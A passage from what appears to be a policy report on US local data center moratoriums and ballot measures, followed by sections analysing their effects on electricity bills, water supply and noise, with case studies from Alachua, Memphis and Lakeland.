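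Residents arrived for the next attempt, at a commission meeting later in September, but the city canceled the meeting because three commissioners, including Welch, were absent, according to The Independent Florida Alligator's *Alachua City Commission cancels second data center meeting* (2026).

On October 5 the commission voted nearly unanimously to approve the first reading of a 12-month moratorium. Rodriguez-Escamilla (2026) reported in *Alachua City Commission approves first reading of 12-month moratorium on data centers* that residents who had studied the agenda were still worried about the ordinance's wording. The commissioners' change of course within three weeks suggests that public pressure mattered, although some may have supported a pause all along and never had the chance to vote for one.

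Alachua's moratorium needed a second reading to become law. No news outlet appears to have reported the result by early December, so it is unclear whether the moratorium is in force.

State law complicates the choice of measure. A 2026 Florida law lets local governments decide where large data centers may go, according to Alachua County, which is a separate government from the City of Alachua. But another state law, SB 180, limits new local land-use restrictions, and the city has joined a lawsuit to overturn it, according to Lightman in *Alachua City Commission increases water rates, joins lawsuit against SB180*.

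Leon County, which includes the state capital, Tallahassee, approved a moratorium more easily. The county commission's chair, Christian Caban, proposed a one-year moratorium on large data centers in June, and commissioners took it up on July 14 (Smith, 2026, *Leon County commissioners to weigh one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers*). On October 13 they unanimously approved 18 months (Harter, 2026, *Leon County commissioners approve data center moratorium*). Caban's position probably helped, because a chair who sponsors a moratorium is unlikely to keep it from a vote. Leon County's moratorium covers only new applications for large-scale facilities, while Ringersen's motion covered every data center in Alachua.

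### Memphis: a tie and a shorter pause

Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, came to Memphis in 2024 as xAI. Its data centers there include Colossus, one of the world's best-known AI computing sites. In August 2026, Councilmember JB Smiley Jr. learned from social media that the company was already building a fourth data center. He decided to propose a moratorium as a result, according to *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’* (Wittenberg, 2026).

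The council's chair, Jana Swearengen-Washington, and Councilmember Yolanda Cooper-Sutton joined Smiley as sponsors. The Memphis Flyer reported that Cooper-Sutton had opposed the company since 2024. Smiley argued that Memphis had no rules on how close data centers could be to schools and homes, how much noise they could make or what they owed the community. *City Council talks data center pause and votes on new MATA board* (Dries, 2026) reported that the city would spend a year writing such rules into the development code it shares with the county.

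The proposal would have paused approvals only for new sites, exempting the company's existing data centers, which had caused most of the anger. The local group Protect Our Aquifer welcomed the pause but acknowledged that it would not "close or reverse" anything already operating, according to the Memphis Flyer. A fourth site already under construction might also have been exempt, depending on which permits it held.

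Memphis requires three votes on an ordinance. The moratorium passed the first on August 18, although Councilmember Janika White asked whether it could expose the city to lawsuits. Opposition had started to form by the second vote on September 1, according to The Daily Memphian's *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall* (2026). The measure passed again, but Councilmember Philip Spinosa offered an alternative that would regulate data centers without halting them. The Memphis Flyer reported that he proposed standards for environmental compliance, utility costs, the aquifer, neighborhoods and local jobs.

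The council was due to take its final vote on October 6 but postponed it for two weeks. The Daily Memphian's *City Council business paused after data center discord* reports that hundreds of people gathered at City Hall and that the council stopped work when the crowd erupted in anger. TMZ's *Elon Musk Data Center Fight Sparks Chaos at Memphis City Council Meeting* (2026), a tabloid account with video, gives a crowd of more than 100. Protesters chanted, two women fought in the lobby, police moved in and the meeting ended early.

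Cooper-Sutton and Smiley, who had both sponsored the moratorium in August, were also quarreling two weeks before the decisive vote. Cooper-Sutton argued with protesters and accused Smiley of repeatedly confusing people, according to TMZ. Smiley said the council should have listened to the residents who came.

On October 20 the longer pause failed on a 6–6 tie. The council then voted 7–5 to halt data center approvals for 135 days, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*, so at least one member who had not supported the longer pause voted for the shorter one. Counted from the vote, the 135 days end on March 4, 2027, so the pause should still have been in force in early December.

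News reports differ on the length of the pause that failed. CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* and Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026) give one year, while West Kentucky Star gives 18 months. On the morning of the vote, CNN's *After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos* (Gainor, 2026) described a pause of up to a year. That night, CNN's *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (Gainor and Reiss, 2026) gave 18 months.

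In August, the proposal was for a one-year pause. The most likely explanation is that sponsors lengthened it before the final vote and some reporters kept using the old figure. This is because CNN had a reason to check the number before changing it. The length of the rejected pause remains uncertain until it can be checked against the council's minutes or the text of the ordinance.

Supporters told the council that they wanted time, not an end to development. Johnathan Isom, who cofounded the community group Young Minds United, said the city needed to study the risks to its air, water and electricity and "establish protection." Councilmember Rhonda Logan described zoning as the council's only tool and said Musk could build in Memphis because the land "was zoned industrial." If Logan is right, the city mainly needs to change which uses it allows on industrial land, and a shorter pause could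 be enough.

The schedule is tight, however. The moratorium took nine weeks from first vote to last, and a zoning amendment also needs drafting, public notice and hearings. The 135 days are well short of the 180 that the AI Now Institute recommends as a minimum. Memphis may have to vote on an extension early in 2027, and its council was evenly split on a longer pause.

### The ballot measures of November 3

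In many places, residents who collect enough signatures can propose a law through an initiative or force a referendum on something officials have already approved. Councils can also put questions on the ballot.

The number of local ballot measures on data centers grew during 2026. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five for the year. Voters decided six before November and favored limits in all of them. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted for restrictions in April, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reported that Monterey Park, California, approved its ban in June by 86% to 14%, stopping a project that was almost ready to build.

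Voters decided another 41 measures in 10 states on November 3. Thirteen of these would have allowed or endorsed data centers, although CNBC described all 41 as restrictions in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The table follows the breakdown in Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (2026).

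| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
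| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Rezoning that would allow data centers | 4 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Data centers as an approved use of one site | 1 | Nevada | Defeated |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Review of certain developments | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

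Only three of the 41 measures were moratoriums. Most of the others that voters approved were bans or lasting rules, so many communities went further than the temporary pauses councils usually adopt. Nine measures were non-binding. Ohio held 21 of the 41, just over half, so the results were less national than the number of states suggests. None of the measures was statewide, although Ohio campaigners had proposed a statewide ban on data centers of 25 MW or more. They needed 413,488 valid signatures by July 1 to put it on the ballot, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation.

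Some of the measures require public votes on individual projects. Grove City, Ohio, will now hold a vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres or uses more than 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a data center proposed for a former General Motors site needs voter approval if it costs more than $450 million, even if the council supports it and it meets every zoning standard.

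Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that favored them. In Illinois, they approved two statements against data centers and rejected five in support. People who are unsure about a ballot question often vote no, which cannot explain the 27 approvals. Redbud Consulting's election tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), sorts measures by what a yes vote would do in order to separate opposition to data centers from this habit of voting no.

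The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated an initiative that would have required a review of certain developments, including data centers. Political Wire quotes a Bloomberg headline that called it the only town to vote "in favor of data centers." That overstates the result, because the measure also covered other developments, and a resident could oppose extra review for industry in general without wanting a data center nearby.

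Early totals were lower because counting had not finished. On election night, restrictions had passed or were leading in 33 contests, according to the Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). In December, Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on two more local measures, and Mandan, North Dakota, on an initiative to prohibit data centers.

Opponents' record of 40 wins in 41 contests may overstate how often American towns would vote against data centers. Residents start petitions where a project has already angered people, and they are unlikely to collect signatures for a measure they expect to lose. But officials and developers also had reasons to avoid votes they expected to lose, and all 13 measures favorable to data centers failed.

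### What polls add

National polls also show opposition, although its size depends on the question. In the Gallup poll mentioned earlier, 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their area. The figure in the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* probably comes from the same survey. In a September 2025 poll reported by Fortune (2025), 44% said they would welcome a data center nearby. The other 56% were not necessarily opposed, because some of them may have had no opinion.

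A poll for Politico found 37% in support and 28% opposed in January 2026, but opponents led by 17 points when it repeated the question in the summer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, found 46% opposed and 26% in support, with more than a quarter of respondents taking neither side. In Gallup's poll, at least 71% expressed opposition. Gallup asked about the respondent's own area, which may explain part of the gap. The answer choices each pollster offered may also explain part of it.

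The think tank's respondents favored new housing by 58% to 15% and solar farms by 47% to 22%, so their opposition to data centers was not just a general dislike of building.

Election results give some indication of how the parties divide. Ohio and Kansas, which usually vote Republican, held 24 of the November measures, and Democratic-leaning Illinois, Maine and California held 12. In August's primaries, a Republican in Missouri won a county nomination after criticizing how officials had communicated about a data center in Festus, the Washington Examiner reported. In Michigan, the climate organizer William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress after campaigning for a moratorium. Both races also involved other issues, so they are weaker evidence than the ballot measures.

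A yes-or-no ballot cannot show which concerns mattered most to voters. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, emphasizes electric bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points to utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had fought over these issues for years.

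### Who campaigns, and who pays

Most of the visible campaigning for pauses comes from residents and environmental groups. Some of the groups are national organizations with local volunteers, like the Sierra Club in Alachua, and others focus on one resource, like Protect Our Aquifer in Memphis. Campaigners can fill a council chamber without winning a majority. Hundreds of people turned out in Memphis, but the longer pause fell one vote short.

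Developers, business associations and construction unions usually lead the opposition to pauses, citing jobs and tax revenue. Unions spoke against the pause in South El Monte, as did a business association similar to a chamber of commerce in Milwaukee. Opponents have an advantage in council politics because they can offer a compromise, such as a shorter pause, an exemption for one project or standards without a pause. They have less room to bargain over a ballot measure, since voters can only accept or reject the text.

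Finding out who pays is much harder. Committees that campaign on a local measure generally report their donations to a city, county or state office, and the rules vary by place. No one appears to have published a spending total for the 41 November measures. Campaigns to sway a council can be even less transparent, because a company that sends employees to a hearing or a group that organizes speakers may not have to file a campaign finance report.

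## Studying electricity demand and household bills

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centers use about 4.5% of US electricity and could use 9.5 to 15% by the end of the decade (Marshall, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, 2026). Many residents fear that this growth will raise their electric bills. Recent studies support that fear in some regions but also find that data centers lowered average household rates in the past. During a moratorium, a local government can find out how much power a project would need, what the utility would have to build and who would pay for it. In most places, however, the state sets the rates.

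### What to find out from the utility

Peak load is the most power a facility draws at any one time. The utility needs enough equipment to meet that load, even if the facility rarely reaches it. Developers often build in phases, so officials should ask for the peak load of the finished campus as well as the first building.

Load factor is average demand divided by peak load. A 100 MW data center that draws 90 MW on average has a load factor of 90%. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a modeling study of Texas, uses an assumed load factor of 90%, while *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) uses 50% to convert capacity into demand. Many operators say they intend to run at full capacity, but industry reports show much lower use, according to *Processing Power* (Kay,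 Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Metered data from an operator's existing sites are therefore better evidence than its forecast.

The date a data center connects to the grid matters because new power plants and lines can take longer to build than a data center. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., tries to secure enough power plant capacity years ahead. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that PJM fell about 6,520 MW short of its reserve target for the year starting in June 2027. A data center that connects during such a shortage puts more pressure on prices than one that connects after new plants open.

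The need for new substations and lines depends heavily on the site. Zhou and colleagues modeled adding the same demand at six places in Texas. At four of them, including Houston and Austin, adding 5,000 MW without new infrastructure left 25 to 140 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet over six months. The same addition at Childress, in northwest Texas, left 18,700 gigawatt-hours unmet, and even 500 MW there caused a large shortfall. Spare capacity across a state is therefore poor evidence that a particular town can serve a large project.

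Jackson and Bernard suggest requiring a "will-serve" letter, in which the utility confirms that it has enough capacity. The letter does not show what the project would cost other customers, so officials also need a list of the planned upgrades, their cost, the share the developer will pay, and what the developer will owe if it cancels after construction starts.

### How much electricity 100 MW represents

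Multiplying a data center's peak load by its load factor and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an estimate of its annual energy use. At a 90% load factor, a 100 MW facility uses 788,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. According to *Energy use in homes*, from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA), the average US household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 10.5 MWh, a year. The data center uses as much electricity as about 75,000 homes.

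| Load factor | Annual energy use of a 100 MW data center | Equivalent number of homes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 438,000 MWh | 41,700 |
| 75% | 657,000 MWh | 62,600 |
| 90% | 788,400 MWh | 75,100 |
| 100% | 876,000 MWh | 83,400 |

The number of homes that use as much electricity as a data center depends on the state. EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* gives 2022 averages of 6,178 kWh per residential customer in Hawaii and 14,774 kWh in Louisiana. At a 90% load factor, a 100 MW data center would use as much electricity as about 128,000 homes in Hawaii or 53,000 in Louisiana.

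Comparing a data center's annual energy use with that of homes can exaggerate how much grid equipment the data center needs. Homes use much more power on a hot afternoon than in the middle of the night, while a data center's demand is fairly steady. The typical home in Zhou and colleagues' model draws twice its average power when demand on the grid is highest, or about 2.4 kW for a home that uses 10,500 kWh a year. By this measure, a data center drawing 100 MW at the peak adds as much demand as about 42,000 homes.

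### How a data center affects other customers' bills

Data centers affect household bills most directly through wholesale energy prices. Grid operators generally run the cheapest available power plants first and turn to more expensive ones as demand rises. In a competitive market, the most expensive plant needed sets the price paid to all of them. A data center can therefore raise costs for households many miles away, even if it pays for its own grid connection. New plants can bring prices back down, but they take time to build.

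Some regions also charge for capacity, which is a commitment by power plants to be available in the future. PJM buys it at auction, normally three years ahead, based on forecast demand. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). A temporary cap held it to $325 in the July 2026 auction. For a home that needs 2.4 kilowatts at the peak, going from $28.92 to $325 would raise the cost of capacity from about $25 to $285 a year, if its supplier bought all of it at the auction price. PJM (2026) cautions that suppliers with their own plants or separate contracts do not pay that price.

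Data centers caused $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July auction, PJM's independent market monitor told Utility Dive. Over four auctions, their share was $29.4 billion, or 46%. In the December 2025 auction, data centers accounted for $6.5 billion, including about $6.2 billion for data centers that had not yet been built, Utility Dive reported. Customers can therefore pay for the expected demand of a data center that the developer later cancels.

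Grid investment for a data center raises bills when other customers pay part of the cost. A utility can charge a data center for a substation that serves only that site. It is harder to divide the cost of a transmission line that serves the data center and also makes the wider network more reliable.

A data center can also lower bills by helping to cover utility costs that barely change with sales, such as maintaining existing lines. For example, a utility with $100 million a year in these fixed costs and sales of 1 billion kWh has a fixed cost of 10 cents per kWh. A 100 MW data center with a 90% load factor would buy another 788 million kWh a year. If serving it added $50 million a year to fixed costs, the fixed cost per kWh would fall to 8.4 cents. If it added $100 million, the fixed cost per kWh would rise to 11.2 cents. If the utility took on the extra $50 million but the data center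 never opened, the other customers would pay 15 cents per kWh toward fixed costs.

### What recent studies found

Watten and colleagues found the strongest evidence that data centers have lowered bills. They compared electricity prices in 48 states from 2015 to 2024 and estimated that doubling data center capacity reduced average residential prices by 3.5% (95% confidence interval, 1.4% to 12.1%). The estimated reduction was about half as large for 2019 to 2024 alone.

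A simple comparison between states could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The study therefore used the length of each state's highways in the 1947 interstate plan to predict where data centers would go. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often follow these highways. The study argues that, after accounting for population and economic output, the old plan affects current electricity prices only through data centers.

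The size of the estimated reduction depends heavily on the use of the highway plan. Comparisons that accounted for differences between states or regions but did not use the plan found almost no effect. Two of the three authors work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. It is safer to conclude that data centers did not raise average household rates nationally through 2024, though they may have raised rates in some places.

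E3's consultancy report *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found slightly higher rates after the first data center arrived in a county. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also linked data centers to a small increase in county electricity prices. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, the increase was no longer statistically significant after accounting for differences between states.

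Kay and colleagues found larger effects on wholesale prices. They modeled which power plants ran each hour from 2021 to 2025, then recalculated prices without the estimated demand from data centers. Data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6% nationally. The increase was more than 10% in a region covering much of Virginia and the Carolinas, but less than $1 per MWh in Texas. Energy makes up about half of a retail bill, so the national increase would add about 1 to 3% to household rates if utilities passed it on in full. By 2028, data centers could raise wholesale prices by 20% with moderate construction, or by 50% if developers build everything they have proposed and use it heavily.

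Zhou and colleagues modeled the effect of adding 371 announced Texas projects, with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts (GW), by 2030. In their main case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh from May through October, or about $14 a month for a home that uses 875 kWh. Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase, and transmission charges cause the other 32%. Depending on the weather year used, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. Allowing new gas plants beside the data centers reduces the main-case increase to 0.92 cents, although those plants would bring air pollution closer to people who live nearby. Developers may never build many of the announced projects, so these figures are not a forecast.

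### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Watten and colleagues used the prices households paid, which include the benefit of spreading fixed costs over more sales. Kay and colleagues examined only the cost of generating power. In their estimates for 2021 to 2025, they also removed the data centers but kept the same power plants, so the estimates don't credit data centers for any plants that companies built to serve them.

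The effect on bills also depends on how much and how quickly demand grows. Watten and colleagues' data cover 21.3 GW of data center capacity added nationwide over ten years. Zhou and colleagues model adding almost twice as much to one state's grid, where existing demand varies between about 35 and 85 GW. A grid with spare capacity can absorb gradual growth and spread its fixed costs over more sales, but it may need expensive new plants and lines if demand rises quickly.

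Timing also helps explain the favorable result, because Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. They warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers, or utilities building for data centers that never open, could reverse the effect they found.

The evidence therefore supports different expectations in different regions. States with growing demand have generally had smaller rate increases, but E3 reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found an exception in the PJM region. For councils there, recent capacity auctions are a better guide than national averages from before 2025. A council whose utility has idle plants and lines has more reason to expect lower bills, especially if the data center pays for its own upgrades.

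### Special rates, minimum payments and deposits

Utilities can put very large customers in their own rate class, with separate prices and contract terms. This makes it easier to charge data centers for the costs they cause. These rates often require a minimum payment, so a developer that reserves 100 MW might have to pay for at least 80 MW even if it uses only 30. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts for large new customers, according to Watten and colleagues.

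A data center's contract with its utility should last long enough to pay for the equipment built to serve it. Suppose a utility spends $60 million on a substation and line for a data center and plans to recover $3 million a year for 20 years, ignoring interest. If the data center closes after five years, $45 million remains unpaid. A contract requiring minimum payments for ten years would recover another $15 million, leaving $30 million for other customers to cover unless the developer also owes an exit fee.

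A deposit or bank guarantee protects the utility if the developer cannot pay, which is especially important when the contract is with a company that owns only the one project. The utility should secure the deposit or guarantee before ordering equipment, because a promise to pay later may be worth little if the project is cancelled.

These terms give customers little protection from higher wholesale prices. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases that data centers cause. Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's market monitor, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules. Bowring proposes that data centers contract for their own generation or buy capacity in separate auctions under 15-year contracts.

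Dividing transmission costs differently would also help only partly. In Zhou and colleagues' model, household electricity prices rise by 1.64 cents per kWh if data centers pay a share of the grid's costs, and by 1.87 cents if they don't.

It can also be hard to tell whether a special rate protects other customers. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that regulators can hardly verify utilities' claims that it does, because assigning costs to one customer is imprecise. This is a reason to ask the utility for its calculations as well as its conclusion, and to have an independent expert check them.

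### Who controls the rates

State utility commissions usually approve the rates of private utilities, so a city council cannot set a special data center rate for those utilities. It can ask the commission or state legislators to act, or make land-use approval depend on adequate infrastructure. Urbano also suggests negotiating better terms when the city renews its franchise agreement, the contract that lets a utility operate there.

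A local pause gives residents limited protection from higher bills. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* points out that a data center in one city can raise bills across the utility's territory and often in other states. If a developer moves its project to the next county, residents may avoid the noise but still pay for higher wholesale prices. Higher bills are therefore a stronger argument for state or regional rules than for a pause in one town.

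A city that owns its utility has more control. Urbano recommends that such cities charge data centers their full cost and approve connections only if developers pay for grid upgrades. They can also require data centers to reduce or shift their power use when the grid is strained. In Zhou and colleagues' model, once the grid has expanded, extreme prices occur in only one to three periods per season, each three hours long, so even brief reductions could be valuable. The study did not estimate how much these reductions would save households.

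### Lakeland: a city that owns its utility

Lakeland, Florida, owns its electric utility, Lakeland Electric, so the city can consider zoning and electric rates together. In June 2026, after a backlash against the proposed Project Swan data center, city officials planned to discuss a 12-month moratorium. The city attorney was to legally define "hyperscale" and study other cities' rules (Bayron, 2026, *Lakeland considers 12-month data center moratorium after 'Project Swan' backlash*). The commission scheduled its first public hearing for July 6 (Bayron, 2026, *Lakeland City Commission to hold first public hearing*).

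Commissioners narrowly approved the pause in August. Its 50 MW threshold suits a city with its own utility, because developers must tell the utility how much electricity they want. The threshold also applies equally to a factory and a data center that place the same demand on the grid.

At the power densities Bommarito gives for hyperscale buildings, the 600,000-square-foot Project Swan would draw 120 to 240 MW, well above the threshold. This estimate is rough, and the developer's request for electric service would be better evidence.

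Lakeland can use the pause to write a special rate for large customers, with minimum payments and deposits, before it considers another project of this size. Because the city owns its utility, it also faces more risk if a data center never opens. A private utility's shareholders may absorb some of the loss, but in Lakeland the loss would fall on the utility's customers or the city budget. The city also earns money by selling electricity, which gives it a reason to favor a large new customer. An independent review of the utility's forecasts would help commissioners judge whether the extra sales justify the risk.

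## Studying water use, noise and air pollution

People who live near data centers often complain about water use, constant noise and generator exhaust, as CoreSite's neighbors did in Denver. The quality of the evidence varies among the three. Utilities meter water, but researchers have published almost no calibrated noise measurements from US sites, and the nearest official air monitor may be many miles away.

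A local government can collect some of the missing data during a pause. Jackson and Bernard list 17 guides from governments, researchers and advocacy groups that officials can start from, but a guide cannot show how much spare water a particular town has. The timing of the pause also matters because cooling demand is highest in summer. Memphis's 135-day pause ends in early March, before the hot weather returns, while Milwaukee's can last through the summer of 2027.

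### How cooling systems use water

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes cooling as two stages. The first moves heat away from the servers, using air or a liquid that circulates in a closed loop, and consumes no water directly. The second releases the heat outdoors. A cooling tower evaporates water, which carries the heat away. A dry cooler blows outside air over coils, like a car radiator. Many newer sites use both methods, running dry for most of the year and adding water on hot days.

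A "closed-loop" data center can still evaporate a lot of water outdoors, because the term often describes only the first stage of cooling. One company building a data center in Indiana advertises a closed loop that recirculates the same water, but it has also secured 8 million gallons a day for the hottest weather. Milwaukee's draft rules would have let small data centers skip a hearing if they used closed-loop cooling, which would not by itself have limited evaporation.

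Evaporative cooling usually saves electricity. Companies reported savings of 25 to 35%, especially in summer, in disclosures that Han and colleagues reviewed. Google puts the saving at about 10%, according to Quartz (2026). The lower figure is probably closer to the annual average. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry-cooled site used 6 to 10% more energy per unit of computing than its evaporative site.

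Newer AI servers may weaken this trade-off because they tolerate warmer coolant. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated liquid-cooled servers in 57 cities. Dry cooling was slightly more efficient than evaporative cooling in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature tested. But dry cooling could work without chillers in every climate only if the water entering the racks was at least 49 °C (120 °F), compared with 33 °C (91 °F) for evaporative cooling. Warmer coolant can also make the chips draw more power. Officials should therefore ask developers for the planned coolant temperature as well as the type of cooling.

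### Turning a cooling design into gallons a day

A data center's water withdrawal is all the water it takes from the supply, and its consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates. Data centers consume about 75% of what they withdraw, compared with about 12% for the average user of a public water system. Withdrawal determines how large the pipes and treatment plants must be, while consumption reduces the water that returns to rivers and reaches towns downstream.

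Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters of water a site consumes for each kilowatt-hour of electricity its computing equipment uses. A constant computing load of 100 MW uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. Multiplying that by the WUE and dividing by 3.785, the number of liters in a gallon, gives the site's average daily water consumption in gallons.

| Cooling design | WUE (liters per kWh) | Average gallons a day | Gallons a year |
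|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative, using water whenever it is above 1 °C (34 °F) outside | 1.214 | 770,000 | 281 million |
| Average of five large US operators in 2024 | 0.55 | 349,000 | 127 million |
| Mostly dry, using water only above 30 °C (86 °F) | 0.026 | 16,500 | 6 million |

The first and last rows use median results from Zhang and colleagues, and the middle row uses company data from Han and colleagues. Water use differs by a factor of nearly 50 between the two designs, so an estimate for a project means little until the developer has chosen a cooling system.

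An annual average can also hide a large daily peak. If the mostly dry site needed water on only 20 days a year, it would use about 300,000 gallons on each of those days. Microsoft requested up to 700,000 gallons a day for a Wisconsin facility that it expected to use an average of only 23,000, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). That peak is 30 times the average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for typical public users.

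A water utility must be able to meet a data center's peak demand, and many have little spare capacity. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of computing with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day of peak water capacity, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate. In the most recent federal survey, from 2006, water systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people averaged 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity.

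Power plants use water as well. Latitude Media, an energy news site, cites estimates that US data centers consumed 17 billion gallons on site in 2023 and about 200 billion more through the plants that supplied their electricity. Most of the water these plants use is not drinking water, and it may come from a different river basin. A town that requires dry cooling protects its own supply but may increase water use elsewhere.

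### What water utilities have measured

One in five respondents to Gallup's survey on data centers cited water consumption, Quartz reported. Whether their concern is justified depends largely on the size of the local supply.

In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used about 550 million gallons of water in 2025, or 1.5 million a day. That was nearly 40% of the city's total and five times what the company used there in 2012. The city and Google agreed to disclose annual water use when the city settled a lawsuit with a newspaper over those records.

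Data centers around Washington, D.C., consume more water but account for a much smaller share of the supply. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin's *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026) combines utility records with estimates for areas that lack them. It puts their 2025 consumption at about 4 million gallons on an average day and 15 million on the peak day. Data centers accounted for 1% of the region's withdrawals and 9% of its consumption, rising to as much as 12% in summer.

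The commission's average for the whole basin is 800 gallons a day per megawatt, or 80,000 gallons for a 100 MW site. This is far below the table's figure for evaporative cooling, partly because about 40% of the region's facilities use only air cooling and many others use cold outdoor air in winter. On a peak day, however, an evaporative site can use up to 8,500 gallons per megawatt, or 850,000 gallons for 100 MW.

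In West Des Moines, Iowa, one data center was the water utility's largest customer in 2024 and 2025, although it uses relatively little in cooler months. Its use in the busiest month was 4.3 times its monthly average. The utility said in 2022 that it would consider more data centers only if they could significantly reduce their peak use. In Newton County, Georgia, where a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, a representative of the county's water authority said it didn't have the water.

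Operators object to comparisons based on peak requests. Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, told Latitude Media that treating peak capacity as normal use is like assuming a car always travels at its top speed. Peak capacity does overstate annual use, but a utility still has to build enough capacity for the hottest day. Google also says it avoids evaporative cooling where its studies find a watershed is under stress.

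Treated wastewater can replace drinking water in cooling towers. Loudoun Water, which serves much of Northern Virginia's data center cluster, delivered more than 750 million gallons of it to customers in 2025. Loudoun Water's *Data Centers and Impacts of Water Supply* says the utility's reuse system and quarry storage have kept it ahead of growth. The Potomac commission cautions that wastewater used for evaporative cooling does not return to the river.

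A local government can find out in 6 to 12 months whether its water system could supply a particular project. It needs the utility's daily records for past summers, the capacity the utility has already promised to others, and the developer's written request for peak supply. The past records also help if the pause does not include a summer. Long-term supply is harder to judge. The commission projects that data centers around Washington will consume 22 million gallons a day by 2050 and more than 80 million on peak days, but these figures depend on how much the industry grows and which cooling systems it chooses. Virginia will have better data starting in 2027, when a new state law will require public reports on water use, according to Virginia Conservation Network's *Safeguarding Water Supplies*.

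### Why a legal noise level can still disturb people

Most local noise limits use A-weighted decibels, or dB(A), which give less weight to low-pitched sound, the kind that residents near data centers often complain about. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) reviewed the public record and found that most complaints with detailed sound data involved steady tones between about 70 and 140 hertz.

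Transformers and fans produce much of this hum. Transformers on the US grid hum at about 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the current. A fan's tone in hertz equals its number of blades times its revolutions per minute, divided by 60, so a six-blade fan turning at 1,180 revolutions per minute produces a tone of 118 hertz. Low-pitched sound travels farther than high-pitched sound and passes more easily around barriers and through the walls of a house, where some rooms amplify it.

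In Sterling, Virginia, a county supervisor saw readings of 51 to 53 dB(A) at a residential property line near a Vantage data center that runs on gas turbines. The readings were below the legal limit of 55, but residents still reported a hum and vibrations. In Great Oak, another Virginia neighborhood, residents estimated that Amazon spent $30 million modifying the fans at its data centers. Noise levels fell by about 10 decibels, to between 48 and 55 dB(A), but low tones remained. Prince William County has since moved toward limits that give more weight to low frequencies.

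Operators often dispute residents' measurements. Atlas Power, which runs a data center near Williston, North Dakota, said its neighbors' readings came from uncalibrated meters. In Southaven, Mississippi, where gas turbines power a SpaceXAI data center, the mayor said the company had met the city's noise requests, but residents disagreed.

The objection about meters has merit because Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed noise measurements from any named hyperscale site in the United States. The best survey they found, which Microsoft commissioned in Australia, measured a backup generator at 75 to 77 dB(A) from one meter away but 52 to 58 dB(A) from 20 to 60 meters. We therefore can't infer much about what a neighbor hears from Bommarito's range of 75 to 85 decibels for data center equipment unless we know the distance. The US record also comes mostly from places where people complained,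 so it cannot show how common the problem is.

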